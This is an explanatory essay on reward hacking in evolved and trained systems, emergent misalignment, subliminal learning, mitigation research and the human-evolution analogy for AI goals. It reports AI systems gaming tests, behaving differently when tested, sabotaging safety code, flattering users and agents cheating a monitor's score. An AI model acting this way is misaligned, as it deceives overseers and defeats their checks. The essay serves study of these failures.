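Selection copies whatever scores well and training reinforces it, whether or not the designer intended it. Both methods can therefore lead to reward hacking, which researchers have recorded in evolved robots, circuits and programs as well as in language models. Since 2025 they have also found that a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to misbehave in areas its training did not cover.

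### How an exploit spreads

Suppose that 1% of the candidates in a genetic algorithm use an exploit that scores 2, while the rest do the intended task and score 1. If the algorithm copies candidates in proportion to their scores, regardless of what the designer intended, the ratio of exploiters to others doubles every round. Exploiters make up 2% of the population after one round and 56% after seven.

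In gradient-based RL, a single model uses the exploit with some probability *p*. In the simplest case, one parameter sets the log-odds of using it, and the slope of the average reward with respect to that parameter is *p*(1 − *p*) times the extra reward. With an extra reward of 1 and a learning rate of 1, one step raises *p* from 1% to only 1.01%, but from 50% to 56%. A rare exploit therefore becomes more common slowly at first and then quickly. GRPO usually divides by the spread of scores within each group, which makes the update from a rare success larger, but an exploit that the model never tries is still not reinforced.

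Either method can exploit an accidental pattern in the data. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which evolved networks were supposed to learn during their lives which foods were poisonous. The experimenters always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by eating every other item. The best networks did this with almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Gradient training would probably have found the same rule, since the rule makes as few errors as real learning would. The experimenters fixed the problem by randomising the order.

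### Evolved exploits and their repairs

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts of such surprises and published 32 of the 90 they received. The accounts show how exploits arise and how people dealt with them, but not how often exploits occur, because the collection includes only the best stories.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This eliminated the towers but produced creatures with a few heavy blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air and improved the score almost tenfold.

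Karl Sims had met a similar problem in 1994, when he scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds and got tall, rigid ones that fell over. He gave each creature time to settle before the scoring began. This removed the stored energy that the exploit needed, so he didn't have to predict what form the next exploit would take.

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs and scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. For one faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.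 The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scores or forbidding certain operations.

In an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, digital organisms evolved to behave differently when they were being tested. Ofria wanted to study how they coped with high mutation rates, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

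Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment. He changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Copying speeds still rose, because some organisms now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that earned them extra processing time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

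These organisms were short programs that could not understand what a test was. Ofria's system deleted the variants that were fast in the test, leaving those that were fast only outside it. Any test used to select systems can have this effect, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when developers have already used that test to choose among candidates.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

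Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip whose connections a computer could reset. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using at most 100 logic cells in one corner of the chip and no clock. Many people thought this was impossible because a signal passes through a cell in under five billionths of a second, while each cycle of the tones lasts at least a tenth of a millisecond.

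Each circuit heard five bursts of each tone in random order, and a device added up its output voltage over each burst. The score was:

score = (1/10) × |*k*₁ × (sum of 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of 10 kHz readings)|

Thompson adjusted *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that passed its input straight to its output scored zero. When the constants were equal, a small measurement effect gave these useless circuits a score that the search could not improve on. An earlier score, which depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed because it did not reward small improvements.

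The genetic algorithm used a population of 50 and ran for 5,000 generations. Each test took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks. The final circuit separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope, and used only 32 cells. Some of these cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them at a constant value. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

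The circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but it began to falter when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. To fix this sensitivity, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages.

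The circuit did the job it was scored on, so this was not reward hacking. Its dependence on one piece of silicon was an unintended trait that the score did not measure. Bird and Layzell describe a clearer exploit in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady alternating signal, from ten transistors. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, but some circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

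### What each method can reach

Ordinary gradient descent could have found the radio only if the engineers had built a model of the circuit that included radio waves, because otherwise the gradient would not have favoured an aerial. An evolutionary algorithm run on a model without radio waves would have missed it too. Layzell's search found it because it tested real hardware and needed only a score rather than a gradient.

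Evolution can also exploit details of a simulation that have no gradient to follow, such as the number of cells in a robot, which changes in whole units. Lehman and colleagues describe a soft-robot simulator that took longer time steps when a robot had fewer cells. Robots evolved to have so few cells that their lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those parts back out, which gave the robots free energy to move.

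Gradient-based RL can avoid this limit because it only needs to differentiate the model's own probabilities. If a game-playing model happens to try a sequence of moves that triggers a bug, the reward makes that sequence more likely, even though nobody can differentiate the game. An ES run on the Atari game Q\*bert found such a sequence, which raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. A coding model that can delete files could similarly learn GenProg's trick after a single lucky attempt.

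For language models, how training explores may matter more than whether it needs a gradient. In the experiment on brief answers described earlier, GRPO sometimes produced meaningless symbols and ES did not. Besides the averaging over nearby networks, Qiu and colleagues point out that RL samples each token from the model's probabilities, so each token is another chance to find an exploit. If a nonsense symbol has a 0.1% chance at each step, it has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 200 tokens. Their ES runs always used the most probable token. They did not test the two explanations separately, and the comparison covered only one model and one flawed reward.

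### When a narrow lesson spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect was weaker in an open Qwen model, which gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time.

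Models in two control groups did not become misaligned. One group was trained on secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but the requests explained that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The change therefore depended on training the models to give flawed code to users who had not asked for it.

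The effect, now called *emergent misalignment*, has appeared in other models and with other kinds of bad advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

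In emergent misalignment, the model learns exactly what its training examples demonstrate, along with something else, so it is closer to a correlated response than to reward hacking. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that the narrow task and the broader misalignment share a basis inside the network. Narrow fine-tuning changed the network's internal activity on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and the two sets of changes had moderate to high overlap. The original model's internal activity on a test prompt also helped predict how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning. The researchers tried different learning schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere.

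Betley and colleagues wrote their flawed examples on purpose. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking during RL could have the same effect, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own RL that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that meant success. As the model learned to cheat, its scores on several unrelated tests of misalignment worsened. In one test, it was supposed to help with code for AI safety research but tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

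Nobody had rewarded sabotage, so this is good evidence that reward hacking can spread into other misbehaviour. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them.

### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a reward that resembles commercial pressure. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. Gradient training then made the winning message more likely. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

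The table gives the percentage of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, detected a problem. The two figures after training are for learning from choices alone and for text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.4, 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4, 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 30.0, 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5, 25.0 |
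| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.0, 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4, 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2, 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0, 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6, 5.5 |

Most rates rose even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase, 188.6% for Qwen's disinformation on social media, amounts to about three extra posts in every hundred.

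The paper's headline comparisons also combine results from different models or training methods. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained on choices alone, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, but the quoted increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

The improvement in persuasion carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou checked. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The evidence that the audience's approval caused the extra falsehoods is weaker. The main comparison was with the untrained models, so some of the change could have come from fine-tuning itself. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have controlled for this, as the neutral condition did in the token-market experiment.

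### Traits passed through lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a side effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything that was not a number, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often. When the teacher and student came from different base models, the student generally did not pick up the preference, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message that any reader could decode.

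A short calculation shows why a shared starting point might matter. Suppose a teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change δ, and let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The dot product of this change with δ is proportional to the squared length of *J*δ, which cannot be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher in the direction of δ, whatever kind of output it copies. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this type.

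The calculation does not guarantee that the student will noticeably pick up any particular trait of the teacher. It also does not directly cover a teacher that has the same parameters as the student and differs only in its prompt, as in the experiment with cats.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, like the perturbations in the large-population ES runs described earlier. The rank is the width of these matrices, so a lower rank leaves fewer numbers to adjust.

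Nief and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it did so in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. With ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, the figure fell from 50% to 20% when the test prompt named ChatGPT instead of Qwen. Most of the trait was tied to the word "Qwen", which was in the prompt throughout training. When the researchers switched off the LoRA correction at that word alone, the preference nearly vanished.

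These results suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for traits to spread between models, but the effect can be strong. At rank 8, the model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when the prompt named ChatGPT in both training and testing. It is also unclear whether the effect is an artefact of LoRA in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

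### Preventing and reversing the damage

Changing how the training task is presented can prevent much of the spread. In Anthropic's experiment, researchers added a line to the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. Similarly, in Betley and colleagues' control group, a legitimate reason for the flawed code prevented emergent misalignment. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not also learn to ignore what people want. The method does not stop the reward hacking itself, so developers still have to fix the score.

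Later training can also reverse emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could realign a misaligned model. But retraining may work only on the kinds of task it covers. When Anthropic's researchers gave their cheating model standard safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. Ofria's experiment similarly showed that good results in one environment don't guarantee good behaviour in another.

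Researchers can also intervene without retraining by adding a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity while it generates text. In the Llama model trained on risky financial advice, two versions of this method reduced the misaligned share from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%. Both raised honesty above its original level, so restoring honesty did not fully restore good behaviour.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to limit reward hacking during RL. The trainer first takes a few steps on clean examples and records the main directions in which the parameters move. During RL, the trainer keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. For example, if a model has two parameters and the only recorded direction is along the first, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The method substantially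 delayed reward hacking, but it can't block an exploit that lies along the recorded directions.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the broadest test of mitigation so far. It used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and building on whichever scored best.

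For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results across three to five tests. With two tests, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, and a method that made no progress on one would score zero. This makes it harder to score well by exploiting a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, and kept one test for each problem hidden from the agents.

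For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test on which to improve their score, the gains did not carry over, which supports using several tests.

However, "mitigated" can mean only partly fixed. In two runs on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. All ten problems already had good tests, and none was emergent misalignment itself. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive long RL on other tasks, the kind of training in which Anthropic's model learned to cheat.

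The agents also tried to exploit their own score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method so that random variation might raise its score. Others imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the monitor may have missed other cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research results are hard to check, automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

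### Does evolutionary training spread traits in the same way?

Some side effects of evolution come from mutation itself. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved programs that filled up with code that did nothing. Mutations in this code are harmless, so programs with more of it had more offspring that still worked. Most mutations are harmful in the short run, so when researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, it sometimes fell to zero, which stopped any further improvement.

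No published experiment appears to have studied emergent misalignment or subliminal learning using ES or a genetic algorithm in place of gradients. The closest results are the loss of accuracy in the token market, where selection acted on prompts, and the forgetting that ES caused in some language models. Neither is a good substitute. Forgetting can result from random drift in the parameters, but there is no obvious reason why such drift would make a model malicious rather than just less able.

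The proofs described earlier give some reason to expect the same spread when mutations are tiny. But practical ES uses larger mutations, and it might end up with a different network that has learned the narrow task equally well.

A fairly small experiment could settle this. Researchers could train two copies of a model on Betley and colleagues' flawed code, one with ES and one with gradient descent, until both had the same loss, and then ask both the same unrelated questions. Both methods should adjust all the parameters rather than use LoRA, since Nief and colleagues showed how much can depend on it. A third copy, trained with ES on secure code, would show how much of any change came from drift alone.

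## Whether human evolution predicts the goals of trained AI

Selection for reproduction produced people who want food, sex and status, and who use contraception to have sex without having children. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use this history to argue that training an AI on a score need not make it want what the score measures. AI Frontiers' summary of the book presents the analogy as an answer to the intuition that developers will get friendly AI if they keep selecting friendly responses.

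### From nuts to sugar

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, opens with the example of squirrels. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the urge spread. A squirrel would need a much better brain to hide nuts because it had worked out that winter was coming and that it had to live until spring to mate, and squirrels' ancestors had to get through the winter long before such a brain could evolve. The urge works well enough, although squirrels seem to lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide.

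A liking for sweetness was easier for genes to build than a concept of nutrition, and it led our ancestors to nutritious food. Now that people can make food much sweeter than anything those ancestors ate, the same liking can make them ill. Yudkowsky and Soares call such desires proxies, and they expect gradient descent to produce them too, because it strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. One of their examples is flattery. Training often rewarded chatbots for pleasing users, and some kept flattering people who were losing touch with reality.

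The argument from human evolution to AI has four premises:

- Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
- Humans ended up with different goals.
- The difference did little harm to fitness in ancestral surroundings but became important when people gained new abilities.
- Gradient training resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this result.

The most modest conclusion people draw from these premises is that optimising for a score *can* produce a system with a different goal. A stronger conclusion is that it *usually* will. Some people also predict a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly increase, as human abilities did, and the good behaviour developers trained into the system does not keep up.

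### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make a more general argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser that searches for parameters with a low loss. The network it produces might also be an optimiser, for example if it has learned to compare plans and choose the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, or learned optimiser. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good behaviour during training, rather than one written by a programmer.

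They use a simple model to explain why training might produce a learned optimiser. It measures in bits how far a search narrows the options. Suppose training can supply *P* bits, and the network will face *N* kinds of situation that each need a different response. Giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of searching for itself uses up *f*(*x*) bits of training. The remaining bits go into preparing responses in advance and have to be divided among all *N* situations, so each situation gets a total of:

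(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 100 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With two situations, the best value of *x* is 1, which gives 50.5 bits per situation, barely more than the 50 from prepared responses alone. With 20 situations, the best value is 10. The network then does all the searching itself and gets 10 bits per situation, compared with 5 from prepared responses. Varied tasks therefore favour learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues think this helps explain why simple fixed responses are enough for plants, while humans can work out what to do in situations that none of their ancestors met.

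The model assumes that training can find the best value of *x*. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished draft, argues that algorithms that search in a loop should generally be hard for gradient descent to find. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, while a search algorithm may not improve the score at all until a large part of it is in place. Current reasoning models write out plans and compare them, which looks like search, but this does not show that they have a stable objective of their own.

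If training does produce a learned optimiser, the score may not determine its objective. Suppose a system learns to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door.

In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the system earns a reward when the lamp is lit. A system whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is to light the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it is given for the light, but training scores only behaviour, so it cannot favour either system.

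Hubinger and colleagues also explain why a network that pursues proxies might score better than one that pursues the real objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing 20 years later. Feeling pain makes this calculation unnecessary. A network with limited computing power might likewise do better by pursuing useful proxies directly than by working out each time what would serve the real objective.

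None of these arguments depends on evolution. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny. A critic who refutes the comparison still has to address the examples of the doors and the lamp.

### Did selection have a target?

Some critics reject the premise that selection optimised humans for fitness. Suppose a breeder lets only pale moths mate. Genes for paleness then have the highest fitness, but she is optimising for paleness, and fitness only measures how strongly she favours it. Fitness is calculated the same way when birds do the selecting. In industrial England, pale peppered moths stood out against soot, so selection favoured dark ones. When the air became cleaner, selection favoured pale ones again.

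On this view, selection favours different traits at different times and has no single target, so there was no reason to expect it to produce minds that pursued fitness. A developer who rewards the same thing throughout training should have a better chance of training an AI to pursue it.

A good answer to the objection is that selection favoured dark moths and then pale ones because in each case their colour helped them survive and reproduce. That reason does not explain the breeder's taste for pale moths. AI training can also reward different behaviour at different times. When a Go program learns by playing against itself, a simple trick may win until its opponents learn to defend against it, although the aim is always to win. A constant scoring rule does not guarantee that a program learns the intended goal either, since the program in the maze did not learn it even though the reward for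 reaching a door never changed.

The critics have a stronger case against the contraception example. People have always wanted not only sex but other things, including having and looking after children, and they limited family size long before modern contraception. Bugos and McCarthy (1984) recorded that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, ended in infanticide. Foragers often have to carry their small children from place to place, and they generally want fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. Most people today still have or want children, and in one 2022 survey only 22% neither had nor wanted any.

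People still have the desires that selection favoured, and how they balance them has always depended on circumstances. Training a model to care about people is arguably more like selecting parents who care about their children than like selecting for fitness in the abstract. Parental care has survived an enormous increase in human abilities, which is mildly encouraging.

However, the argument about AI requires only that people's old desires now have different effects, even if people have acquired no new ones. For example, birth rates in many countries are now too low to maintain the population. Broad desires such as curiosity and fear of death do not specify particular actions, so new knowledge can change how people act on them. People have always hated disease, but for most of history they could do little about it. They then eradicated smallpox less than two centuries after the first vaccine.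 Someone who had studied only earlier human behaviour would have had little reason to expect that. Developers face a similar difficulty when they try to predict how an AI system will behave once it is more capable from how it behaved when it was less capable.

### Selection builds a learner

Selection and gradient descent act on different things. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an outer algorithm, which makes the changes, from an inner one, which acts. When developers train a program to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is usually gradient descent and the inner one is the player. In human evolution, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain. Unlike a trained Pac-Man player, which can already play, a newborn brain still has most of its learning to do.

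In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that both evolved and learned in a world with food, obstacles and predators. Each creature had an action network, which controlled its movements, and an evaluation network, which rated how good or bad its situation was. Its genes set the action network's starting weights, which changed as it learned, and the evaluation network's weights, which stayed fixed. The world supplied no rewards. A creature whose evaluation network rated predators as good would learn to run towards them and get eaten. Over many generations, selection produced evaluation networks that gave high ratings to useful things.

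Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, also combined selection with learning. They trained each network briefly by gradient descent, scored it, and used the scores to choose parents. Each parent passed on copies of the weights it had before training, with random mutations, so offspring could not inherit what their parents had learned. One task was to match items such as birds and fish with their attributes. Over 4,000 generations, the networks got no better at this task before training, but the number of passes through the data they needed to reach a set standard fell from 1,597 to 148.

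eLife, which published the study, describes its evidence as incomplete. The result does illustrate how selection can improve a system's ability to learn without improving what it can do at birth. It does not test what goals such a system would acquire.

Pope concludes from this difference that ancestral and modern humans come from separate training runs. A modern city dweller has a brain much like her ancestors', but it has learned from modern surroundings all her life. Developers worry that one trained system will behave differently when its surroundings change. Because ancestral and modern people are different systems, Pope thinks the mismatch between human values and genetic fitness provides no evidence about AI.

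Pope is right about the difference, but "no evidence" is too strong. If people had kept trying to spread their genes as widely as possible after inventing contraception, that would have been reassuring about trained AI, so the fact that they did not must be at least slight evidence for concern. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the mismatch resulted from features that only evolution has.

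As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 50% chance that optimising for a score usually produces goals that differ from the score, and a 50% chance that this rarely happens. If the human mismatch had a 90% chance of arising in the first case and 30% in the second, observing it should raise their confidence in "usually" from 50% to 75%. But if the peculiarities of evolution made the mismatch 90% likely in both cases, observing it should not change their confidence. Pope's argument is a reason to raise the 30% towards 90%, though people who find the analogy useful think it should not go all the way.

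If people with nearly the same genes can develop different values because they have different experiences, a model's values may also depend on the details of its training. Developers train each new model on new data, often with new methods, so they cannot assume that it will have the same values as the last one.

Researchers also disagree about how much of human motivation comes from learning. In his answer to CuriousApe11, Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give less weight to learning within a lifetime. If genes specify motives in detail, then selection shaped human goals fairly directly and is more like gradient descent.

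### Reward need not become the goal

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward shapes what a system does without necessarily becoming what it wants. In the simplest gradient-based RL, one update is:

change in parameters = learning rate × reward × slope of the log-probability of the action taken

A reward of 2 changes the parameters in the same direction as a reward of 1, but twice as much. This happens even if the model has no information about the reward and does not pursue it. If a model has never tried to tamper with the program that calculates its reward, training has never directly reinforced tampering.

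Turner's point supports the claim that a system's goal can differ from the score used to train it, but it also casts doubt on treating every such difference as a failure. Developers who reward honest answers want an honest model, not one that pursues high rewards. Similarly, someone who breeds guide dogs wants dogs that guide people safely, and doesn't need them to try to be chosen for breeding. It is therefore odd to judge human evolution by whether people try to maximise their fitness.

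A better test of AI training is whether the model acquires the motives its developers meant to reinforce and acts on them in new situations. The system in the door example could still fail this test, because its developers wanted it to seek doors but may have taught it to seek red things. Turner's argument also does not rule out reward-seeking models, since a model that happens to try tampering may be rewarded for it.

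### Knowing the aim and having it

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans could not have inferred from anything they saw or heard that DNA existed. To make people want to spread their DNA, selection would have had to build in a model of what DNA was and how actions affected it, which would have required a long description in the genes. Hunger and pain are much simpler to specify because they relate directly to what the body senses.

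Language models can represent their developers' aims. A model has usually processed many discussions of honesty, kindness and human welfare before developers start training its behaviour. Some developers also describe the character they want a model to have in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Training can therefore use concepts the network already has, instead of relying on crude substitutes as evolution did. This may be the best reason to doubt that AI systems will repeat the mismatch between human goals and reproductive fitness.

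However, it is possible to represent an aim without having it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a model can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. A model trained only to predict text can continue a cruel character's speech as readily as a kind one's. Similarly, biologists who understand inclusive fitness do not usually try to maximise their own.

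The biologists, though, already had their motives when they learned about fitness. A language model usually learns the concepts before most of its training on behaviour. Developers can therefore try to train it to act on a concept it already has, which evolution could not do, but they still need examples that distinguish the intended concept from similar ones.

A model can often get good user ratings either by being helpful or by making users think it is helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current models have learned to seek approval, and the persistence of sycophancy gives this some support. Developers can respond by rewarding models that correct users' mistakes, even when the users dislike it. Small changes in the training examples can matter a great deal, as they did in the emergent misalignment experiments.

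Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from evolution, but they think the difference could make matters worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive. Our ancestors benefited from looking friendly, and with so little room in the genome, the simplest way to produce that appearance may have been to make people who were friendly. A network with billions of parameters can store far more patterns of conversation, so it might learn to appear friendly in each situation without being friendly.

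This account of human kindness is speculative, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits evolved. The difference in storage may also reduce the risk that training produces learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that fitting a brain's design into DNA favours such optimisers, because a search procedure takes less space than a long list of responses. Gradient descent sets a network's weights directly, so it doesn't have to compress the design in this way.

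### Breeding and childhood as alternative comparisons

In January 2026, a critic of the book proposed selective breeding as a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders choose which traits to reward and can control the animals' surroundings, just as developers choose how a model is scored and what text and tasks it trains on. Breeders can also produce traits that would be a handicap in the wild, such as the tiny size of a toy dog.

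The results with dogs are fairly encouraging. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. Belyaev's foxes also became friendly to people within a few generations. But breeders still have to wait for useful genetic variation, and a dog's genome has no more room than a wolf's for a detailed description of what people want.

Dogs are also less capable than their owners, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about how systems more capable than people would behave. A dog with superhuman abilities might love people and still arrange their lives to suit itself, for example by never letting them leave the house.

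Learning within a lifetime is closer to gradient training than evolution is, because brains and neural networks both learn by adjusting huge numbers of connections. Both also seem to learn partly from prediction and partly from reward. A child can learn what its parents want, as a language model can learn what its developers want. Most people come to care about others to some extent, and value particular people and activities as well as the pleasure they bring. This fits Turner's view that reward does not have to become the goal.

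However, parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding. Lying, stealing and humiliating other people can all feel good, whereas developers can decide not to reward a model for them. The billions of people who have grown up are also weaker evidence than their number may suggest, because they all inherited similar reward systems from the same evolutionary history. Human kindness may depend on those systems, and a neural network does not start out with anything equivalent.

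| Feature of AI training | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Learning within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose what to reward | No | Yes | Partly; parents can give praise or treats but cannot choose what the brain finds rewarding |
| People choose the learning environment | No | Largely | Partly |
| Updates directly change the system that acts | No, they change the genes of later generations | No, for the same reason | Yes |
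| The learner can represent the trainer's aims | There is no trainer | Only to a limited extent | Yes |

### What one example can show

Human evolution is only one example, but it is enough to show that selecting organisms for their effects can produce an intelligent being with goals other than the selection criterion. Most gradient training also judges a system by its outputs, so it could have the same result. The maze and lamp examples make this plausible even to people who reject the comparison with evolution.

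One example is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. If only one intelligent species in five ended up with goals that differed from the selection criterion, humans could easily be that one.

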